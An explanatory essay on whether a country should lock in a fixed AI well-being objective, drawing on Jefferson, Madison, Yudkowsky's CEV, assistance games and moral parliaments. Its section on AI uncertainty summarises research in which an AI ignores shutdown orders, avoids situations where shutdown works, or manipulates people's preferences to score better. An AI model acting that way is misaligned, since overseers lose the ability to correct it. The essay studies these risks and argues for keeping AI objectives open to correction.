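These errors are a reason to leave the score open to revision only if later people are likely to correct them. MacAskill expects moral views to improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy, and one of his chief examples is the Quaker campaign against slavery. Hanson, at Overcoming Bias, doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much, so he doesn't expect much from it in the future. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), Schliesser agrees that the world needs peaceful moral campaigners but denies that they are enough. The end of American slavery supports his view, since it took a civil war as well as a campaign.

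Looking back at history doesn't settle whether values have improved, because aimless drift would look like progress too. Suppose each generation's values move one unit away from its parents' values, in a random direction. The typical distance after k generations is √k units, so Norlanders' values would typically be one unit from their parents' values, two from their great-great-grandparents' and three from those of their ancestors nine generations back. Every generation would therefore see history as leading step by step to its own values. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that, by many older moral standards, the present deserves condemnation for its decadence and its lack of honour and respect for elders, so the committee of 1800 might see the two centuries leading to modern Norland as a decline.

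Some corrections are hard to dismiss as drift, though, because they depend on facts. In one of Williams's examples, a society that wants to stop killing dolphins needlessly may have to make one moral discovery, that it is wrong to kill self-aware beings without need, and three factual ones: that dolphins are self-aware, that certain fishing nets kill them, and how to feed people without those nets. Later Norlanders will almost certainly know more facts of this kind, and they will know from experience how the 2026 score affected their lives. Williams criticises the American ban on alcohol for this reason. Congress wrote the ban into the constitution, which made it hard for later politicians to end it, even though they would have seen how it worked.

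When women and former slaves gained a public voice, they could describe what the old arrangements had been like for them. If values change because more of the affected people have been heard, the change is more likely to be an improvement than a shift in fashion.

Even if values changed without improving, that wouldn't justify freezing the weights. If well-being depends partly on what people want, new wants change what is good for them, and the old weights will measure their well-being incorrectly. A hedonist score has less of this problem because it can keep counting pleasure while the things that please people change.

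Williams addresses his argument to moral realists, who think that some moral views are correct regardless of what anyone believes. If there are no moral facts, "error" needs another meaning. MacAskill proposes replacing the correct view with the preferences a person would have after ideal reflection. The first premise then becomes the claim that today's Norlanders would reject parts of their own score if they knew more and thought for longer, which is very likely true.

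The second premise becomes harder to defend because later Norlanders will begin their reflection with different values. They may reach conclusions that today's Norlanders would dislike however long they thought about them. Suppose a woman doesn't believe in moral facts and is confident that reflection would never weaken her attachment to family life. The argument from error gives her little reason not to bind her great-grandchildren to it, and she might want to.

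### The right of each generation to govern itself

Another argument that could still give her a reason is that each generation is entitled to govern itself, whether or not it will do so better than the one before. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He answered that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces but not use it up.

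Jefferson reasoned that a man's claim to his land ends when he dies. If an owner could leave debts on it that his heirs had to pay, he could consume the income of several generations in his own lifetime, and the land would belong to the dead. A generation has no right to do this either, because its rights are only the sum of its members' rights. Jefferson concluded that generations relate to each other as independent nations do.

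To find out how long a generation's decisions could last, he used a French table of 23,994 deaths. He imagined a society in which that many people are born every year and live to the ages in the table. At any time it would have 348,417 people over 21, and half of them would be dead after 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and argued that every public debt, law and constitution should expire after that time. Enforcing one for longer, he wrote, would be "an act of force, and not of right."

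Norlanders live longer. If their numbers were equal at every age and they all died at 84, half of those over 18 would be dead after 33 years. By Jefferson's method, the 2026 score would expire in 2059.

The number is more precise than the principle behind it. A Norlander who turns 18 the day after the vote would have no more say in it than one born in 2040, but the rule would bind her until she was 51. Jefferson also did not address who belongs to "the living". He enslaved hundreds of people, who had no part in government.

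He anticipated the objection that later generations can repeal the laws they dislike. He replied that the power to repeal would be as good as an expiry date only if the majority could always get its way, and that in practice factions, bribery and unequal representation prevent this. Norland's law is worse than the ones he worried about because it doesn't allow repeal at all.

James Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the living can claim the earth only in its natural state. The dead have improved it, and people who benefit from the improvements owe something in return. A debt taken on to repel an invasion, for example, also benefits people who are not yet born, and 19 years may be too short to pay it off. He also warned that if every law expired on a fixed date, property rights would expire too. Property would lose value as the date approached, and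 people would fight over the new rules. A constitution that kept coming up for renewal would lose the respect that comes with age, and the country might at some point be left without a government.

Madison seems right about debts and property, but neither point helps justify a fixed well-being score. If Norland borrows in 2030 to build village schools, taxpayers in 2060 may still owe part of the loan, but that doesn't oblige them to value village life. And if they changed the score's weights in the next budget, nobody's property rights would lapse.

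Madison also thought that Jefferson's principle went too far. If people are bound only by what they have expressly agreed to, a majority can't bind a minority, and the laws don't apply to anyone who has just come of age. His solution was to assume that people tacitly assent to an established law if they don't object to it. This works reasonably well for a law that objections could change. But if no parliament can ever change the score, silence may only mean that people have given up. Madison still valued Jefferson's principle as "a salutary curb on the living generation", to stop it from imposing unjust or unnecessary burdens on its successors, and even this weaker version counts against Norland's law.

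If Norlanders complain about the fixed score in 2200, defenders of the law could answer that it hasn't harmed them, because most of them would never have been born without it. *Justice Between Generations* (Meijers, 2018) describes several replies to this kind of argument. The one that suits this case best comes from the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who argues that an act can wrong people without harming them. For example, somebody who secretly reads your letters wrongs you even if it does you no harm. Similarly, a parliament can wrong its successors by taking away their power to govern themselves, even if they owe their existence to its decision.

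### Helping people whose ideals we don't know

We can leave people the power to govern themselves without knowing what they will do with it. The American philosopher Martin Golding doubted in 1972 that we owe very distant generations much more than this. He thought we have obligations to future people only if they belong to our moral community, which depends on whether our ideal of a good life applies to them. The more distant they are, the less we know about their conditions and their ideals. He suggested that if we have an obligation to distant generations, it may be not to plan for them.

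In a footnote to *Justice and Future Generations*, the philosopher Clayton Hubin objects that Golding's view leads to an undesirable relativism. The objection seems right, because poisoning the water of people in 2300 would be wrong even if we found their values completely alien. Partridge (2001), in *Future Generations*, discusses a similar view by the philosopher Avner de-Shalit, who thinks shared culture and similar morals unite us with later generations in one community. De-Shalit accepts that this community will fade as moral outlooks change. Mogensen (2019), in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, considers whether we may care less about more distant generations, roughly as we do about distant relatives. Even if we may, that doesn't give us a right to rule them.

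Golding's doubt applies most strongly to planning people's lives, and much less to leaving them useful things. Partridge retells a story from the Volga famine of 1921, in which peasants in a starving village refused to eat a store of seed grain, saying, "We do not steal from the future." They didn't need to know what their grandchildren would believe, because people need food whatever they believe. Unlike seed grain, a fixed well-being score also determines what resources are used for, so Parliament can't defend it as a gift to the Norlanders of 2200 without knowing whether they would want it.

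### Reasons to fix some things

A country may still have reason to fix some values. If values can drift without improving, they can also drift towards cruelty. In 2070, a majority of Norlanders might want to stop counting speakers of the minority language in the well-being score. A right that an ordinary majority can't abolish would protect those speakers.

Jefferson's principle that the earth belongs to the living supports such rights, because the living include minorities as much as the majority. A generation that abolished elections would be using its own right to govern itself to take that right from its children. MacAskill describes a more general "lock-in paradox," in which a society has to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

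Countries have also tried to entrench terrible things. In 1861, as Southern states were leaving the Union, the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment in the hope of preventing a war. Williams gives it as an example of what not to do. If enough states had ratified it, the federal government would have had no power to abolish slavery, and no later amendment could have changed that. Four years later, the country adopted the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery and is also very hard to repeal. Being hard to undo was therefore only part of the trouble with the Corwin Amendment. It would also have kept millions of people permanently out of political life, while the Thirteenth Amendment began to let them in.

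Leaving every value open would also shape later generations. Children raised where every value is up for debate will differ from those raised with a settled faith, and some parents would consider that a loss. MacAskill hopes that "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" values will guide the future. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, replies that promoting such values isn't the same as accepting deep disagreement, because accepting it would mean tolerating close-minded people too. He adds that MacAskill's movement presumes to legislate for humanity without the consent of the living or the unborn.

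This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks openness is neutral. Still, people who grow up with open debate can usually return to a settled faith if they want one, whereas people under Norland's law couldn't leave the 2026 score. Openness can also cause irreversible losses, as when a language dies because each generation was free to drop it. Parliament might therefore protect a few fragile traditions so that later Norlanders can decide whether to keep them.

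How tightly a fixed rule binds later people depends on whether it fixes an end, a constraint or a procedure.

| What parliament fixes | Example | What happens if parliament was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An end | The AI must maximise the 2026 score | The AI pursues the mistake in every budget |
| A constraint | The AI may never pay for torture | Later Norlanders lose some options but can pursue any good life that the constraint allows |
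| A procedure | Two successive parliaments must agree to change the score | Correction takes longer |

Suppose the Norlanders of 1800 had given an AI a fixed end, fixed constraints or a fixed procedure. A fixed end would have made the AI oppose most of the changes that later Norlanders are proud of. Constraints would have had mixed results: "let nobody starve" would have done good for two centuries, while "let nobody leave the church" would have been harmful. A fixed procedure might have worked better than we would expect, even if it excluded most of the population. In many countries, parliaments elected only by men gave women the vote.

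The categories can overlap in practice. If changing the score requires every citizen to agree, the score will never change, so the procedure fixes the goal. A constraint can also be so detailed that it permits only one way to live.

It isn't wrong to fix a value merely because later generations would reject it. If the Norlanders of 2126 came to approve of torture, that would be when a ban was most needed. But parliament should be very sure of whatever it fixes, and it can be much surer that torture is wrong than that living near family deserves a weight of 0.60. A constraint such as a ban on torture also requires only one correct judgement, while a complete score requires a correct judgement about everything it includes and everything it leaves out.

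### When the AI has influenced the verdict

Suppose that by 2060 most Norlanders reject the old weight on living near family because the AI's budgets and chatbots changed their minds. Their rejection is then poor evidence that the weight was mistaken. Say an official initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it was. If, without AI influence, most people would have an 80% chance of rejecting the weight if it was mistaken and a 20% chance if it was sound, their rejection would raise her estimate to 80%. But if the AI had a 90% chance of leading them to reject the weight whether it was mistaken or sound, her estimate should stay at 50%.

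If the AI has held people to their earlier values, their approval is also little evidence that the score is sound, because they will probably approve of it either way.

The rejection matters more because citizens have a right to govern themselves. Democracies don't cancel the votes of people whom advertisers have persuaded, and if officials could ignore any new opinion by blaming it on the AI, they could keep the old weights forever. The citizens of 2060 should therefore be able to change the weight, even if their opinion doesn't prove that the old one was wrong. But if a minister or a company steered the AI towards this result, the citizens are partly carrying out somebody else's decision. It would then be reasonable to stop the influence, tell people about it and ask them again later, but not to keep the old weight against their will indefinitely.

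It is harder to know what to do when the AI has kept people from ever rejecting the old values, because nobody complains. Norlanders who would have come to love travelling, if the AI hadn't kept making village life easier, don't feel that they are missing anything. Their tacit assent is especially weak, since they missed the experiences that might have given them a reason to object. What they would have wanted should carry some weight, but nobody can ask them, and officials who claim to know could use that to overrule what people want now.

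The experiment with a hundred AI-run and a hundred council-run districts would give better evidence. If residents of the council-run districts came to reject the 2026 weights after trying other ways of life, parliament could no longer treat contentment in the AI-run districts as a good reason to keep those weights.

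## Ways to keep the measure open to revision

Parliament needs a way to replace the 2026 weights if it no longer trusts them. A good mechanism would correct mistakes in the score, work even if the AI has influenced what people want, stop ministers or companies from manipulating the score for their own benefit, and still determine which budget the AI should adopt this year. None of the proposed mechanisms does all four.

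### Expiry dates and citizens' assemblies

The simplest mechanism is an expiry date. Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years, and Norland could have its weights expire after four years. Before each deadline, the statistics office would repeat its surveys. An assembly of 150 citizens chosen by lot would then hear evidence over several weekends and propose a new score for parliament to vote on.

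Ireland has used such an assembly for a harder question, whether to keep the near-total ban on abortion that voters had put into the constitution in 1983. In 2017, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended letting parliament legalise abortion, and a year later about 66% of voters agreed to lift the ban. The assembly helped the country revise a value that an earlier generation had entrenched, though it didn't have to set numerical weights.

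An assembly can also find mistakes that a repeated survey would miss. If the score omits the minority language, asking the same questions every four years won't reveal the omission, but a teacher from one of the closed schools can tell the members about it.

The lag formula of Tomašev and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much regular updating helps. A moderate pull from the AI doubled the lag in people's values, from 0.04 to 0.08, when each update closed a tenth of the gap between the AI's picture of those values and the values themselves. The lag would be 0.44 if each update closed only 1% of the gap, and 0.044 if it closed all of it, so in that model fast updating removes nearly all the lag that the AI adds.

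Fast updating also responds to chance differences in who is selected, though. Suppose the weight that individual Norlanders would give to living near family has a standard deviation of 0.15. The average of 150 randomly chosen people then has a standard error of 0.15/√150 ≈ 0.012, so two such assemblies would differ by 0.02 or more about one time in four, even if nobody in the country had changed their mind.

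Parliament must also decide what happens if it can't agree on new weights in time. If the old weights stay in force, anyone who benefits from them only has to block an agreement to keep them. Norland could instead repeat last year's budget, without the AI maximising anything, until parliament agrees. This favours whoever did well last year, but it stops the AI from moving the budget any further in the same direction.

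Choosing members by lot makes it hard to bribe them in advance, but a minister who picks the witnesses and writes the question can still steer them. An AI that drafts the briefing papers can too, since influencing 150 people is easier than influencing five million. Even if the briefings are perfect, ten years of AI budgets may already have shaped the members' preferences. Evidence from the hundred council-run districts would help them notice this.

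### An AI that is unsure of its objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants designers to stop giving AI systems a fixed objective. In what he calls an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person says and does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, showed why such a machine may accept correction. Suppose Norland's AI is considering closing some village schools to pay for a railway. It doesn't know how much citizens care about the schools, so it estimates a 60% chance that the plan would be worth +10 to them and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. It can close the schools, drop the plan, or propose it to parliament and wait for a decision.

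| What the AI does | If closing is good (60%) | If closing is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the schools | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Drops the plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks a parliament that knows the answer | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The AI does best to ask parliament first, because parliament stops the plan in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI never does worse by leaving the decision to a perfectly rational person, and that it does better if it thinks the plan could do either good or harm.

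Real parliaments make mistakes. If Norland's gives the right answer with probability q, asking is worth

0.6 × 10q − 0.4 × 10(1 − q) = 10q − 4

which is more than 2 only if q is above 0.6. If the AI were 95% sure that closing the schools was good, it would ask only if q were above 0.95. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the AI accepts correction only from someone more likely to be right than it is.

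Sometimes a person shouldn't be able to switch an AI off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. But an AI that was too confident in its estimates of what people want wouldn't let parliament switch it off either. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concludes that fallible people can keep supervising an AI only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want.

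The AI's uncertainty may also end. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI which needs people's knowledge would do better to learn what they know and then act alone than to obey them. If it expects to reach that point later, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off. Defenders of assistance games can reply that an AI which has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting. This is true, but it assumes that the learning would end at the right answer. As a comment on the forum LessWrong points out, many researchers wanted AI to accept correction because they doubted that it would.

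An AI can be uncertain about the details of its goal without doubting the goal itself. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) jokes about an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. Similarly, Norland's AI might be uncertain how to weight its 31 dimensions but certain that nothing else matters. If speakers of the minority language protested, it would take this as evidence about a dimension already on the list, such as trust or income, and not as a sign that one was missing.

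*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of how a single mistake can make an AI ignore correction. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person values. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, so that the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. Because both values exceed 1, a robot with this error takes the risky action whatever it learns about the person, and it ignores an order to shut down. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the 2 the person can gain at most.

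If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe action, switch off a robot that disobeys, and expect to gain 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations where the order works if it can. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down, but then even a robot without the error shut itself down.

Changing values are a further problem, because the standard game assumes that what the person wants is fixed. Suppose Norlanders give family a weight of 0.60 for thirty years and 0.30 for the next ten. An AI that treats all forty years as evidence about a single fixed weight will estimate 0.525, far above the current 0.30. Its designers could instead have it assume that values change. It would then never become certain about next year's weight, so it would also have a reason to keep asking questions. It could still do better on its objective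 by changing people's answers, as with any objective that follows current preferences. Its designers also choose whom it learns from, and if they choose the cabinet, it will learn what the cabinet wants.

### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The AI would act where those wishes agreed.

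Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A doesn't really help him. Most cases are harder, and Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be doubtful. The result may be unpredictable (spread), contradictory (muddle), or hard to explain to the person as they are now (distance). The AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and where people's wishes don't converge, it should leave their options open.

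In Norland, the AI would model how each of the five million citizens might think after decades of learning and discussion. It might find that nearly all of them would want the score to count loneliness, but that their views on villages and railways depended on which arguments they heard first. It would then add loneliness to the score and leave decisions about the railways to parliament.

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid making the values of 2004 permanent. He asked whether we might look like barbarians in a few years, and criticised people who would give an AI a short list of moral principles with no way to correct it if it was wrong. Under his proposal, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." The whole procedure could even be replaced if people's extrapolated wishes favoured another.

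This could correct deeper errors than the other mechanisms here, but it is very hard to check. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the year 2000, and thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Norlanders will keep some of their present mistakes if they may reject any result that shocks them, but without that power they can't tell moral progress from a fault in the program. Yudkowsky considers letting a "Last Judge" look at the outcome and switch the AI off, but not change the outcome.

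People's wishes may also never converge, which LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the proposal's main problems. Yudkowsky hoped they would, because many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, and because one group's hatred tends to cancel out another's while goodwill adds up. He accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case the AI should stop. *Positive Alignment* aims for many actors with different goals, rather than assuming that flourishing has a single endpoint. Partial convergence would be enough for Norland, as long as parliament decided the rest.

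Yudkowsky would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive when the AI starts. Animals and later generations would count only if those extrapolated wishes included them. He admitted that 80% of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to rule this out with a list of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. People who agree with him about lists may still think that a few rights are safer than a prediction of what billions of hypothetical people would decide.

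Norland could use a modest version. Yudkowsky thinks that someone helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to if given an explanation. The AI could predict what an assembly will conclude after hearing evidence for a month, and the office could compare the prediction with what the members decide. If the predictions proved accurate, parliament could use them to choose questions for the next assembly. They would be little evidence of what Norlanders would want after a century of reflection, because nobody can check a prediction about that.

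### Forecasting moral change

Another way to anticipate how values will change is to study how they changed in the past. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, trained language models on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, so that each model would answer moral questions roughly as people of its time did. They then tested whether an AI could follow the changing values, predict later ones, and interact with simulated people without holding back the development of their values.

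Some of their methods retrained the AI on the newest values. Others extended the trend in values into the future. Suppose Norlanders gave family a weight of 0.70 in 1966, 0.68 in 1996 and 0.60 in 2026. An AI retrained on the newest values would use 0.60 for 2056. A straight line through the last two points gives 0.52, and a curve through all three gives 0.46.

Forecasting didn't clearly do better than following. With one common training method, the best forecaster scored 29.5 at predicting later values, against 23.3 for the best follower. With another, the best follower scored 31.7 and the best forecaster 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. Over 99% of the documents were in English, and the models reflected historical trends only to a limited degree. The researchers also acknowledge that extrapolating a trend can't produce an idea that nobody has had yet.

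A more serious difficulty is that Qiu and colleagues' prediction test counts an AI's values as better if they are closer to those of later centuries. To stay neutral, they deliberately avoid assuming which direction of change is right, so their method will follow a society that becomes crueller as readily as one that becomes kinder. Between 1907 and the 1930s, around thirty American states passed laws allowing forced sterilisation. A good forecaster in 1925 would have predicted more of these laws, and a government that followed the forecast would have sterilised people sooner.

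A forecast can also cause what it predicts. If the AI adopts the predicted 0.46 in 2026, it will close village schools early, and the children who grow up without them may well care less about living near family. Whoever makes the forecast would have great power over those children.

Forecasts are more useful as warnings. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) trains language models to predict how groups in China and the United States will answer the next wave of a values survey, taking account of events in between. Norland's parliament could learn from such a forecast that a railway designed for 2056 depends on a weight that is likely to change. Parliament would still have to ask whether people had good reasons for changing it.

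### A parliament of theories

Norland could use a moral parliament to give weight to several theories of well-being at once, instead of choosing one and revising it later. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be right. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives the example of 40% for utilitarianism, 30% for Kantianism and 30% for virtue ethics. An AI would simulate the delegates' debates, bargains and votes, and carry out what they decided.

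Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, support a parliamentary approach after considering arguments that evolution shaped our moral beliefs in ways that make them unreliable. Such doubt is a reason not to give any one belief complete control.

Suppose Norland gives delegates for hedonism 40% of the seats, those for desire theory 35% and those for an objective list 25%, and asks the delegates to spend the leftover billion crowns.

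| | Hedonism (40%) | Desire theory (35%) | Objective list (25%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood drug | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5.65 |
| Summer cabins | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5.80 |
| Evening classes | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4.35 |

The cabins win narrowly, because they score at least fairly well on every theory. But averaging the scores treats a hedonist's 10 as equal to a list theorist's 10. If the list theorists had used a scale from 0 to 100 and multiplied their scores by ten, the classes would have won. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) deals with this situation, in which the theories' rewards have no common scale.

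Voting avoids the problem. The cabins beat the drug by 60% to 40% and the classes by 75% to 25%, whatever scales the theories use. With other rankings, though, the votes could go in a circle, as they did with schools, roads and parks.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that a moral parliament would be harder to game than a single objective, and that an unsure delegate could ask people for help. The parliament does seem harder to game when only one theory rewards the AI's influence on people. If the AI could easily make people want less, the desire theorists might approve, but the list theorists would object. The parliament is weaker against capture, because whoever assigns the seats can decide the result. It also can't correct an error that all its members share. A parliament in 1800 might have had delegates from several schools of theology but none who held that a servant's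 happiness counts as much as a master's.

### Keeping options open

All these mechanisms are ways to find a better score. Norland could instead ask the AI to leave later citizens able to live well in many different ways, whatever they come to value. This is close to the capability approach, applied to people whose wishes nobody knows yet. For example, the AI could compare three budgets by how well Norlanders could live in 2056.

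| Budget | If they want village life | If they want to travel |
|---|---|---|
| Only villages | 9 | 3 |
| Only railways | 4 | 9 |
| Some of each | 7 | 7 |

An AI that maximised the 2026 score would spend only on villages, while one that made the worst outcome as good as possible would choose some of each. The mix also has the best average score if the chance that people will want village life is between 40% and 67%. If that chance were 90%, the mix would average 1.4 points less than spending only on villages (8.4 − 7). That loss could be reasonable as protection against a bad outcome, but parliament would have to accept a similar loss for every value that might change.

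Options protect well against capture, since people who can read, move, organise and vote can resist a government that misuses the AI. They protect less well against influence by the AI, which could leave every village school open and still persuade parents not to send their children.

Somebody also has to decide which options matter. Keeping a language alive and keeping a hundredth brand of shampoo on sale both preserve an option, and a simple count would weigh them equally. Because almost every building project closes off some possibility, a strict rule against closing options would leave the AI almost unable to act. Parliament could set minimum levels for a short list of important capabilities and require special approval for anything irreversible, such as draining the last wetland. The AI would still need another way to choose among the budgets that met these requirements.

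### Comparing the mechanisms

| Mechanism | Corrects errors | Resists influence by the AI | Resists capture | Guides decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry and assemblies | Those that members hear about | Partly, if people control the evidence | Fairly well, if ministers don't set the agenda | Yes |
| Assistance game | Wrong weights, but not a wrong model | Poorly | Poorly, if it learns only from rulers | Yes |
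| Extrapolated volition | Potentially very deep ones | Only if reflection would undo the influence | Hard to judge, because nobody can check the result | Not yet |
| Forecasting | Only if the trend is an improvement | Poorly | Poorly | Yes |
| Moral parliament | Those that some theory recognises | Fairly well | Depends on who hands out the seats | Yes |
| Keeping options open | Leaves them for later people to correct | Partly | Fairly well | Only a little |

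The assembly looks the most useful for Norland, largely because its failures are visible. Citizens can see who chose the witnesses, and they can complain. When an AI extrapolates wishes or simulates delegates, a mistake may look exactly like a surprising but correct answer. The other mechanisms could help the assembly without replacing it. For instance, the AI could ask assembly members about the weights it was least sure of.

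### Who revises the revision procedure?

None of these mechanisms is neutral. As Yudkowsky puts it, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Choosing an assembly by lot means assuming that citizens' views deserve equal weight and that children and foreigners shouldn't take part. An assistance game gives weight to what people choose, and extrapolation to what they would choose after reflection.

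Even the voting rule favours somebody. If parliament needs a two-thirds majority, 34% of its members can keep the old score when the vote is on changing it, or abolish the score when the vote is on renewing it. A simple majority treats both sides alike, but it lets 51% of members remove the minority language from the score.

Norland might try to avoid this problem by adding a procedure for choosing procedures, but that procedure would also embody values. *The Specification Trap* (2025) discusses two versions of this approach: giving the AI rules for resolving conflicts between values, or encoding a procedure for constructing values instead of the values themselves. It argues that revision must be able to change the framework through which people understand their values, not just happen faster. In Norland, that means an assembly should be free to conclude that the country shouldn't have a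 well-being score at all.

One reply to the regress is that people who disagree about values can often agree on a procedure. Yudkowsky suggests a test for this, in which Islamist terrorists who are building a powerful AI and fear making a mistake ask what precautions they would want an atheist to take in their place, and then take those precautions themselves. Norland's village party and railway party could each ask which rules they would accept if the other were going to run the assembly. Neither would accept a rule that let the governing party choose the witnesses. The test works only between people who admit that they might be wrong, and a party sure of staying in power has little reason to use it.

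Another reply is to start with the procedure that is easiest to leave. Yudkowsky preferred a collective decision to granting each individual their own wish, because a collective can later let individuals go their own way, while separate individuals might never be able to return to deciding together. He admitted that if libertarians are right, this choice wrongs people in the meantime. Norland could follow the same principle by allowing the procedure for changing the score to be used, with a longer delay, to change the procedure itself. A majority could use this to end all further revision, so parliament would have to make that change harder than the others, which is again a value judgement.

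The regress doesn't make revision impossible, because people can reasonably use a procedure that isn't neutral. They already use imperfect procedures to improve other imperfect procedures, as when parliaments elected only by men extended the vote to women. Carroll and colleagues found flaws in all eight of their objectives but remain cautiously optimistic for a similar reason: people manage, without any general theory, to help friends whose preferences change, and societies function despite impossibility results about combining different people's preferences. Norland can't prove that its assembly is the right judge of well-being, but it can choose one that hears complaints about itself and has the power to act on them.
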